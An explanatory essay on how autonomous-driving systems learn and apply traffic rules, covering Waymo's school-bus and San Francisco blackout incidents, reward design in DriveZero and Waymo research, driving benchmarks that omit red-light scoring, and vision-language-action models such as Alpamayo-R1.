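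Suppose a car from Yonkers reaches a red light in the Bronx, and its plan is to stop and then turn right. The language model would have to find the passage about red lights and identify its exception for cities of a million or more people. New York's statute doesn't name New York City, so the model would also need the city's population. If the description of the scene mentions no sign permitting the turn, the new plan should be to wait for green.

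This approach needs no recordings from the new place, and a change in the law requires only a new text. It also avoids copying drivers' bad habits, such as rolling stops. A language model has also learned from a large dataset, but one in which people state and explain rules. If the car then waits in the Bronx, it does so because of what the language model learned from text, not what the driving model learned from drivers.

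LLaDA's first proposed use was as an adviser for tourists, and in that form it corrects a plan only when the driver asks. But a tourist who thinks turning right on red is legal everywhere sees nothing unexpected at the light and has no reason to ask. A driving model trained in Yonkers would have the same problem in the Bronx. Checking every plan against the law would solve this, but it would require running a language model constantly and relying on its description of every scene. If the description leaves out a small sign, the model can give the wrong answer even when it reasons correctly.

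The researchers surveyed people about how useful and accurate LLaDA's advice was in difficult situations. The survey didn't test whether a car could carry out that advice in traffic. Newer driving models can reason in words, which could remove the need for a separate adviser.

### A border as a test

Crossing a border is mainly a context test, and a harder one than the truck carrying traffic lights. The lights on the truck don't apply to anyone, but a light in the Bronx is a real signal with a slightly different meaning from one in Yonkers. The truck case is also more complicated in Germany, where regulations from the Bundesministerium der Justiz allow traffic signs on vehicles. These signs apply while the vehicle is moving and override fixed signs, so a car has to distinguish a sign in use on the back of a truck from one that is cargo.

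Foreign signs also test whether a model can interpret signals in a new form. A model trained in America that has never seen a German green-arrow sign has to infer that the sign permits a turn but, unlike a lit green arrow, requires a full stop first. The sign is also an exception to the red light beside it, so the model has to determine which takes priority. Some of its American training still applies, since a police officer's signals override the lights in Germany too.

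A controlled version of the border test would use one simulated junction and change only the location the car receives. At a red light, the car should stop and then turn right when the way is clear if the location is Yonkers, but wait if it is the Bronx. The tester would then add a sign that reverses the local rule and check that the car's behaviour reverses too. A car that always waits would fail in Yonkers, and a model with no information about location would have to fail in one place or the other. Wayve's rising pass rates for right turns on red measure only whether the car turns where it is allowed to, not whether a car that has learned to do so in America still waits in Germany.

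## Waymo's robotaxis at school buses and dark traffic lights

Even when engineers give a car the right rule for its location, the car still has to recognise when that rule applies. Two situations in late 2025 tested this ability in Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver in several American cities. That autumn, school districts began to catch them driving past stopped school buses. In December, many of them stalled in San Francisco when a power cut left traffic lights dark.

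These incidents don't test pure imitation. At the time of ChauffeurNet, the planner in Waymo's cars combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. In recent filings, Waymo still describes features that its engineers designed for particular situations, but it doesn't disclose how much of the current software learned by imitating drivers. Waymo had already built in rules for school buses and dark traffic lights, so the failures provide little evidence about whether a network could learn those rules from recordings, and more about what a car needs besides the rules.

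Waymo's cars can request remote assistance, which means information or advice from a worker somewhere else. The worker doesn't drive the car.

### A bus that becomes a traffic signal

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median. On four-lane roads and roads with medians, the law varies by state, so the right action depends on the place, as it does for right turns on red. In Texas, drivers must also stay stopped while the signals are on, and many of the violations involved cars that stopped and then left too early.

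NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a video from Atlanta appeared in the media. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street on 22 September towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

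In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded many more violations, and the school district had documented 19 by 20 November. In one, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. The safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

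In an email on 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it five days later. The recall didn't take any cars off the road, because Waymo owned them all and had updated their software between 5 and 17 November.

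### Why the cars moved off

Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

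If this is right, the car had detected the bus and begun to yield, but wrongly gave one sensible rule priority over another. The software treated the need to keep out of the bus's way as an exception to the duty to stay stopped, and the law contains no such exception. This closely resembles a failure of the exception test. The November update reversed the priority.

The features for priority vehicles predated the August release, but Waymo says they hadn't caused this behaviour before. A change to the prediction method apparently exposed a conflict between two rules that had rarely mattered. This supports a common argument for learning from drivers, that engineers can't foresee every conflict between written rules. Waymo doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was a learned model, so the fault could have begun in a learned component and become dangerous because of a written rule.

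Waymo's explanation doesn't seem to cover every violation. The company received 20 citations in Austin between the start of the school year and 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (2025). The recall report, filed nine days later, linked only 12 citations to this fault. Even if all 12 came from Austin, the other eight had a different cause or one Waymo hadn't yet identified, unless the district and the company counted differently. Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, something else must have caused them.

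### Violations after the update

The Austin district complained that five violations had happened after a letter Waymo sent on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against Waymo's fix, because the company was still installing it for much of that time. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 violations by mid-January. The later ones are stronger evidence, including one on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

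The best-documented case happened on the clear morning of 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't enforce rules. A school bus had stopped on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

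Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car stayed where it was and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to its right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

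The car waited while four human drivers went past, and left only after it received a wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active, so it wasn't simply copying the traffic around it. It was also the right question, because under Texas law the duty to stop depends on whether the signals are active. An intervention test would change that same fact by showing the same bus with its signals on and then off. The car's behavior would have complied with the law if the answer had been correct.

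The worker's mistake can't be the whole explanation, though. The car needed help because its software hadn't determined whether the signals were active, even in clear weather and daylight. It also relied on one person's answer while its cameras could presumably still detect the flashing lights. A cautious driver would look again before moving if a passenger told her the bus wasn't loading.

Waymo's cars passed at least one more Austin bus after that, on 25 March, and the NTSB is also investigating that incident, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

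### Most incidents came after the fix

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo says it finished the update. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

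That majority is surprising, because Austin had recorded 19 of its first 24 violations by 20 November. NHTSA must have counted many incidents from later months, other places or Waymo's own records. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises the filing.

The fix could also have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars illegally passed ten school buses a month for two months before the update and five a month for six months after it. The update would have halved the rate, yet 30 of the 50 incidents would have happened after it. But the later incidents show that the cars still had some fault, whether old or new, because a complete fix would have left none.

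Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This and NHTSA's statement could both be true, because the later incidents may all have happened between November and March, or some may never have led to a citation. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to discuss how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating.

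Neither Waymo nor the investigators have reported a collision in the school-bus incidents. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but that crash didn't appear to involve a school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin before the district reduced them.

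Human drivers commit far more violations in total, but they also drive far more cars. If Waymo's cars made up one in 500 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, and committed violations at the average rate, they would account for about 20 of 10,000 violations a year. Their actual 24 in less than half a year would be worse than average. If they made up one in 100, the average rate would produce about 100 violations a year, and 24 in five months would be much better. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week nationally, but that doesn't show how often they do in Austin. NHTSA has asked how often each car has encountered a stopped bus.

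Training data from ordinary traffic in Austin would include many human drivers passing stopped school buses and rolling through stop signs. Replacing Waymo's written rules with imitation of the public would therefore be a poor remedy.

### When San Francisco's lights went out

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Videos described by Fortune (2025) show Waymo's cars stopped in the road, some of them in the middle of junctions. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) also reports that fire trucks and city buses were stuck behind the stalled cars.

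Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars follow a rule of treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, and so many did so at once that the requests piled up while the cars waited.

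The system coped early in the blackout but got much worse in the evening, which is how a queue behaves once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose remote workers can answer 50 requests a minute. Cars seldom wait long if they send 40 requests a minute. But if they send 60, the backlog grows by 10 every minute and reaches 600 cars after an hour, when the last car in line faces a 12-minute wait. The backlog grows even faster if stalled cars block other robotaxis, which then ask for help too.

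Emergency workers also had trouble reaching Waymo. One of the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with its hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo eventually suspended service and told its cars to pull over.

Even a car with the right rule for dark traffic lights has reason to check before applying it, because glare or a truck in the way can make its camera miss a working light. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 10,000 is dark, and that the system detects every dark light but also wrongly reports one working light in 1,000 as dark. About ten of every 11 reports of a dark light will then be false. Treating every reported light as a four-way stop would send cars through red lights.

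If a power cut darkens nine in ten lights in a district, the odds reverse, and the same report is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A human driver can see that the shop windows are also dark, but a car that classifies each light separately lacks that context. Waymo's main change was therefore to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. It also revised its confirmation procedure, which dated from when it had fewer cars, and promised to improve its emergency planning and training for first responders.

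Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have knocked out the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the workers' advice as unsafe, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. The last explanation fits the company's account best. Fortune reports that Koopman also attributed the stalls to a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

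That distinction gives the software a little too much credit, since Waymo designed the cars to depend on the workers. Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4, the industry's category for cars that handle their own failures, within set areas and conditions, without a person taking over. Smith says a car arguably shouldn't count as Level 4 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way that a human driver wouldn't.

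The power cut resembles the new-form test, because cars must treat a dark light like a stop sign even though it looks nothing like one. The 7,000 crossings show that Waymo's cars could usually apply the rule in this form, although Waymo had supplied the rule in advance. Police officers also directed traffic at some junctions that day. Those junctions were natural new-form tests too, with a hand signal in place of a light, but Waymo's account doesn't describe how its cars responded to the officers.

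### Perception, planning or a wrong answer

The incidents probably don't have a single cause:

| Event | Closest test | What the cars did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, before the fix | Exception test | Yielded, then drove on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Planning, after a mistaken prediction |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Intervention test | Stopped, asked about the signals and left after a wrong answer | Human error, after uncertain perception |
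| Dark lights in San Francisco | New-form test | Crossed thousands, but often stalled while waiting for help | Too many requests for remote assistance |

A context test would use a school bus with its signals off, and none of these events involved one. A car that stopped for every school bus would have avoided all the violations, but it would fail that test and block traffic. This trade-off also explains why Waymo wanted its cars to keep out of the way of buses.

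Unusual light patterns may explain some of the violations after the fix. Lung and Carlson, in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo and the Austin district met in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The bus on 12 January had strobing lights, and the car asked whether the bus's signals were active, which is consistent with a perception problem. If that is the cause, the school buses were also a new-form test, and targeted recordings could help, as extra examples of merging helped Li Auto's model. Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so any shortage of examples must involve particular light patterns rather than stopped buses in general. But collecting data on light patterns doesn't prove that Waymo found them to be the cause.

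Human error is well documented only for the 12 January incident. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what the worker in Michigan could see, how clear the picture was or how much time the worker had. It is also unclear in how many other incidents a car requested help. The car's software could be better than the violations suggest if workers often gave wrong answers, or worse if the cars usually left without requesting help.

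In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the missing evidence in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked when a car or a remote worker may decide to pass a stopped bus, how Waymo detects such buses, and whether its approach varies by location. For each incident, it also requested video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do. These records could show whether a car had missed the signals, expected the bus to leave, or detected everything correctly and driven on anyway. The public documents don't include Waymo's answers, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

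## Teaching a driving model the state of the light

Waymo's engineers wrote rules for school buses and dark traffic lights into the car's software. Engineers can also build a rule into a network's training by adding a label for the state of the light, which the network learns to predict, or a penalty for crossing the stop line on red. Recent studies found that both methods reduce violations, with some drawbacks.

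### Heavier weights and three blank tokens

In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in only about 1.5 per cent of the frames in their driving recordings, and setting off from rest in about 2.8 per cent. If every frame counts equally, a network can be bad at both and still have a low average loss. The researchers, at the chipmaker Qualcomm, tried to fix this in a vision-language-action model, a driving model built on a network already trained on images and text. The model receives half a second of front-camera images, the car's recent motion and its route, and predicts a path for the next five seconds.

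They first gave rare manoeuvres more weight. For each frame, a program checks what the human driver did over the next five seconds and raises the frame's weight if the driver braked hard, slowed by more than 30 per cent or set off from a standstill. Rarer events get larger weights, up to a limit of 15. The program then divides every weight by the average weight so that the overall loss doesn't grow.

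If hard braking had a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1, hard braking would make up 13 per cent of the total instead of 1.5 per cent.

These weights depend only on how the driver moved, so braking for a red light counts the same as braking equally hard for a pedestrian. A network that brakes because the car ahead is braking would also benefit as much as one that brakes because the light is red. The researchers therefore also trained the model to output the state of the light.

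The model processes its inputs as a sequence of tokens, and the researchers added three blank ones, one for the traffic light and two for the stop line. The model fills them in as it combines the images with the route and the car's motion. Two small extra networks then use only these tokens to predict whether a light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. Training penalises wrong predictions, using correct answers from existing perception software, so nobody has to label the recordings by hand.

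ChauffeurNet received the state of the light as an input, but this model has to find it in the camera images. Labels could help it tell a traffic light from other red lights. In *Training traffic light behavior with end-to-end learning*, Wildi, Alahi and Visser (2023) pointed out that a network might mistake a car's rear light for a red traffic light.

### Fewer overshoots and more false stops

The researchers compared the model's predicted paths with what human drivers did at traffic lights:

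| Version | Crosses the line at red when the human didn't | Stops at green when the human drove on | Error in speed at the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 m/s |
| With the extra tokens | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.77 m/s |
| With the extra tokens and heavier weights | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 m/s |

Together, the two changes prevented five overshoots per 1,000 red-light cases and added seven false stops per 1,000 green-light cases. If red and green cases were equally common, total errors would rise slightly. The model may therefore have become more cautious without getting better at telling red from green. The changes could still be worthwhile, since running a red light is much more dangerous than stopping at a green one.

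The error in speed at the stop line is more encouraging. It fell by 13 per cent, whereas needless braking at green would have increased it. But the study gives no uncertainty intervals, so a change as small as half a percentage point in overshoots could be due to chance.

The average displacement error over three seconds fell by about 10 per cent near traffic lights and stop lines, from 0.274 to 0.247 metres. It fell by just as much elsewhere, so the changes seem to have improved the model's predictions overall. The full version also had smaller errors than three other driving models trained on the same data, including Alpamayo-R1, which can generate explanations of its driving.

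The changes also made up for some missing data. Trained on about 70 per cent of the recordings, the full version matched the ordinary model trained on all of them in displacement error, red-light overshoots and speed at the stop line, but it made more false stops at green. Under Li Auto's power law, losing 30 per cent of the data would increase displacement error by about 7 per cent.

Labels for signals have helped other models too. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six existing planners to locate and classify traffic lights and signs. On nuScenes, this cut average displacement error from 0.72 to 0.63 metres for the planner VAD and from 0.34 to 0.29 metres for Orion. The researchers also gave the planners a short description of which signals controlled the car's own lane and where that lane led. A car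 needs this kind of information to pass the context test, but here it came from a separate module trained on labels, and displacement error doesn't show whether the planners used it to obey signals.

### A light the model can report but may not use

Sudhakar and colleagues found that their extra tokens agreed with the perception software about the colour of the light in 93.7 per cent of cases, but they caution that this doesn't show that the planner uses the information. Researchers could test this by changing the light token from red to green, much as the Othello researchers edited the network's internal board, and seeing whether the planned path then crosses the line. They could also check whether the token was right each time the path crossed the line at a red light, which would separate misread lights from faults in planning.

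All the study's tests were open-loop. The model's inputs included 1.6 seconds of the car's past motion, so it could have predicted some stops just by extrapolating from braking that had already begun. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't replace closed-loop tests.

### Imitation with a reward for safety

A reward can teach a model what to do in situations that human drivers rarely get into. Waymo researchers made this argument in 2022 in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy to maximise

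expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions.

The second term is ordinary imitation, and λ sets its weight. The researchers expected imitation to guide the policy in common situations and the reward to take over in unusual ones.

The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road. Its collision part was min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. A car 0.4 metres from the nearest vehicle gets −0.6, and a car more than a metre away gets zero. The researchers left the rest of good driving to imitation because it is hard to describe in a reward.

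They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and tested each policy in ten-second simulated drives. In the table, a failure is a collision or leaving the road, and every policy trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings:

| Training method | Failures in all test drives | Failures in the hardest 1% | Distance covered compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.6% | 5.8% | 98% |
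| Imitation in closed loop | 2.5% | 4.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.6% | 4.3% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 2.6% | 88% |

The combination failed much less often than the other methods on the hardest drives. Across all drives, it did about as well as closed-loop imitation but made less progress along the route.

The reward did not cover traffic lights. The policy received their state as an input, but it could learn to obey them only from human drivers or from the collisions caused by disobeying them. In a sample of 80 difficult scenarios, the researchers found that the combined method had one failure caused by running a red light and closed-loop imitation had two. They counted only violations that led to a collision, so these figures exclude cars that ran a red light at an empty junction. They attributed the remaining rule violations to the lack of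 an explicit reward for obeying traffic rules, and suggested adding one.

### DriveZero and the red-light reward

*DriveZero*, the Xiaomi system that scored above the human driver on NAVSIM, doesn't learn from human paths. In the first of its two training stages, a policy called DriveRL learns entirely by trial and error in simulation. It receives the positions of other road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. Each simulation starts from a moment in nuPlan, a public set of driving recordings, and then continues according to what DriveRL does. The simulator ran up to 196,608 scenes at once, and training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

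In the second stage, a planner takes camera images and the car's own motion as input and learns to copy the paths DriveRL would take from the same recorded moments. This is still imitation learning, but the planner imitates DriveRL instead of a human driver.

In one comparison on NAVSIM, a planner trained on DriveRL's paths scored 93.6, slightly below the 93.9 of one trained on human paths. The score rose to 94.4 when the researchers also used DriveRL to generate paths to other destinations from the same starting points. Recordings of human driving don't include these alternatives, because each driver took only one route.

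At each step, DriveRL's reward is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆/110),

where h is a penalty for a collision or leaving the road, d is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal. The six q values run from 0 to 1 and score such things as comfort, position in the lane and speed. They multiply, so a score of 0.5 on one of them halves that part of the reward even if the other five are perfect. A run has 110 steps, five per second.

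This reward has no term for red lights, and it can favour running one. Training discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step. If the goal is beyond the junction, waiting ten seconds (50 steps) at a red light reduces the value of the goal bonus from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.3. The car would gain about 0.2 by driving through an empty junction, but with crossing traffic it would risk a collision penalty of 1.

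The researchers studied traffic lights in a separate, smaller set of experiments. They first compared a policy that received the state of the lights as an input with one that did not, and rewarded neither for obeying the lights. The policy with the light data scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher on all six nuPlan tests, probably because a red light predicts crossing traffic and the simulator penalises hitting that traffic. A policy that practises in simulation can have such collisions and learn from them, unlike one that only copies careful drivers.

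The researchers then added a reward for obeying red lights. In scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, the violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. But all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

The researchers point out that nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations. That explains why the improvement earned no points, but not why the scores went down. The new reward may have made the car hesitate in other places, as the Qualcomm model did at green lights. Cars that ran red lights may also have gained points for progress. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

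Of these two policies, the one with the better nuPlan score runs red lights almost twice as often. The version of DriveRL used for the system's main results has no red-light reward.

### Benchmarks that leave out red lights

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how nuPlan calculates its closed-loop score. It takes a weighted average of scores for time to collision with other road users (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies this average by scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making at least some progress. None of these scores covers traffic lights, so a car that runs a red light at an empty junction can score 100. A car that drives perfectly except for a progress score of 0.9 gets about 97.

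Karnchanachari and colleagues infer the state of the traffic lights in nuPlan from the movement of traffic, not from images of the lights. Their program marks a light green if vehicles are moving through the junction in the direction it controls, and red if vehicles are slowing down or standing in the lane approaching it. These labels record what Hart's observer would notice, that traffic is stopping or going. If a driver ran a red light, the program could mark it green, and a queue behind a broken-down lorry could make it mark a green light red. Some of DriveRL's recorded violations may therefore be labelling errors.

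NAVSIM uses recordings from nuPlan, and its first version doesn't score red lights either, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). DriveZero outscored the human driver on that version, which is evidence that the planner avoids collisions and makes good progress, but not that it obeys traffic lights better than people do.

A planner trained to do well on such a score has less need to look at the light. *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows a planner crossing a junction with traffic lights while the part that scores its possible paths attends mostly to the rear camera. The researchers suggest that scoring traffic-light compliance might help. This is a single example, and attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses.

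NAVSIM's second version does include traffic lights. A path that crosses a stop line on red gets zero for the whole scene. But *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced this version, waives the penalty if the human driver committed the same violation in that scene. The researchers wanted to avoid penalising manoeuvres that the situation justified. This protects a planner that follows an officer's directions through a red light, but it also protects one that copies a driver who simply ran the light. (The waiver doesn't apply to the benchmark's synthetic scenes, according to *WA-JEPA* (2026).)

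Traffic-light scores on this version are so high that they barely distinguish between planners. In the results DriveZero's researchers collected, every planner scored between 97.6 and 100 per cent for traffic lights. The planner LTF got 98.1 per cent in the synthetic scenes despite an overall score of only 25.1, while the best version of DriveZero, with an overall score of 57.1, got 98.4 per cent.

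These percentages can be high even when a planner runs many red lights, because most scenes may not require the car to stop for one. Suppose the car has to stop for a red light in one scene out of 20. A planner that ignored every light would still score 95 per cent, and a score of 98.4 would mean that it ran about a third of the red lights it should have stopped for. It would be more useful to report the share of violations among only the scenes that require a stop.

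### What a penalty can teach

A penalty for crossing on red can correct one serious weakness of plain imitation. In simulation, a policy that has learned to follow the car ahead can run a red light when it reaches an empty junction. The penalty then discourages it from relying on the car ahead, which should help it pass the intervention test.

It is harder to decide whether the policy has then learned what a red light means. Arguably, it has learned only a second regularity, that crossing on red leads to a penalty. It would resemble the person in Hart's account who rejects the rules and stops only to avoid trouble. But that person may know exactly what the rule requires, including its exceptions, whereas the policy learns only what the penalty program checks.

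People learn rules through correction too, and Sellars thought that every rule-follower begins that way. A learner who loses marks on her driving test for running a red light may later understand the rule fully, so learning from a penalty doesn't prevent understanding.

The strongest evidence that a driving model learned more than a second regularity is that DriveRL improved when it received the state of the lights, even though it got no reward for obeying them. It may have improved because it learned that crossing traffic could be moving when its own light is red. If so, it learned part of what Brandom would expect of someone who has the concept, and something about why the rule exists. Researchers could test this by changing only the light at a junction where a wall hides the crossing traffic, and seeing whether a policy trained without the red-light penalty slows down.

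If an officer waves the car through a red light, a program that checks only the light and the stop line will penalise the car for obeying the officer, so training will teach it the wrong answer to the exception test. Imitation gives the network some examples of drivers following officers, but a strong enough penalty would override them.

nuPlan's labels happen to avoid this mistake. If an officer is waving traffic through, vehicles are moving across the junction, so the program would probably mark the light green. But the policy wouldn't learn anything about officers. nuPlan has no separate category for them, so an officer would probably appear as an ordinary pedestrian, as in ChauffeurNet's drawing. On the road, the same policy would receive the real state of the light from the car's cameras, and it would have no information that the officer had overruled it.

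A penalty for crossing on red doesn't apply when a traffic light is dark. The labels in the Qualcomm study allow only red, green or no light, so a dark light would probably count as no light, and no label would indicate that the car should stop. Practice in simulation could teach a policy to be careful at dark lights, but only if engineers included junctions where the power was out and other drivers took turns. They could also penalize failing to stop there and exempt cars directed by an officer. They would then be writing out the traffic code case by case, which is much of the work that learning from recordings was supposed to avoid.

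## Driving models that can state the rule in words

Engineers may not have to write out the traffic code case by case, because much of it is already in the books and web pages used to train large language models. These include highway codes, practice questions for learner drivers and long arguments about who had right of way. They cover exceptions that drivers rarely meet and give reasons that recordings of driving leave out.

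Vision-language-action models, such as the one in the RedLight-VLA study, could use this knowledge in a car, because they learn from text and images before they learn to drive. LLaDA, which adapted plans to local traffic codes, kept its language model separate from the driving software. Vision-language-action models use one network for both language and driving, and many of them write a short explanation before they output a path.

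Such a model can write that a car must stop at a red light and explain why. But if it learned to explain from text and to drive from recordings, the two abilities might be largely unconnected.

### Passing the theory test

*DriveQA* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tests how well models know traffic rules, using questions like those in a driving theory exam. The language models of the time did well on basic rules but had trouble with numbers, complicated right-of-way questions and variations in signs. Extra training on the questions improved their answers. Newer models would probably do better.

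Recognising a gesture is a different skill from knowing the rule about it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025), Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested general-purpose models on gestures people make to traffic. Without special training, the models fell far short of an expert baseline. A model like this could explain that drivers must obey a police officer's raised hand and still fail the new-form test.

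The labels in driving datasets don't always specify what the driver should do. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model of the same name, reproduces an older dataset's caption for a scene with a construction worker at the roadside. The caption tells the driver to follow the worker's instructions but doesn't say what they are.

The paper also points out that DriveQA's questions have no direct link to what the car does, so a model can pass the theory test without being able to drive. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites CausalDriveBench, a 2026 benchmark that tested both abilities. Across several driving models, accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of the predicted paths.

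### How Alpamayo-R1 gets from images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video to give it physical common sense. The researchers added 100,000 driving examples labeled with the important objects in each scene and the reasons for the next action.

In the experiments, the model receives images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent motion and sometimes its route. It converts each image into tokens and then writes its reasoning. At a four-way stop, for example, it wrote that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and other traffic and had to yield to two vehicles already in the junction.

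A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and how sharply the path curves. The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in ten steps. Suppose the right acceleration is −2 metres per second squared and the random starting value is 0.5. An ideal network would output the difference, −2.5, and adding a tenth of that at each step would bring the value to −2. Going from images to path takes 99 milliseconds.

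The action expert receives the written reasoning along with the model's information about the images and the car's motion, so it can use the reasoning, but the design doesn't require it to.

### Learning to give reasons

The researchers trained Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, then on 700,000 video segments labelled with a "Chain of Causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes.

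The labelling method tries to prevent causal confusion. For a stop at a traffic light, the key moment is usually half a second before the driver starts to brake, before the car's motion shows that it is stopping. The labeller first lists possible causes using only the two seconds before that moment. The labeller then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, picks a decision from a fixed set, and writes an explanation that mentions only the causes already listed. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

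Two of the instructions matter for traffic rules. Human labellers discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which should remove many rolling stops. They must also prefer the immediate cause, so if a car is waiting in a queue at a red light, the text should mention the stopped car ahead and not the light. That explanation is sensible, but the text then doesn't show whether the model has noticed the light.

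The method has no obvious place for an officer who waves traffic through on red. None of the 15 decisions on its fixed list is obeying a hand signal. For a car that sets off at a traffic light, the key moment can't come before the light turns green, which in this case would be after the car had left. A labeller could still record the officer as a cause, because the list of causes is open-ended, but the standard procedure might never select the clip.

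Imitating these texts wasn't enough. The researchers found that the model could mention things that weren't in the scene, or give an explanation that contradicted its path. They therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- Another model compares the explanation with the labelled one and gives it a score from 0 to 5.
- A program checks whether the explanation and the path describe the same action, and gives 1 if they do and 0 if they don't.
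- A third reward favours paths that are smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

This raised the reasoning score by 45 per cent and the agreement between explanations and paths by 37 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, since training rewarded both. None of the rewards directly checks for red-light violations.

### What the reasons added

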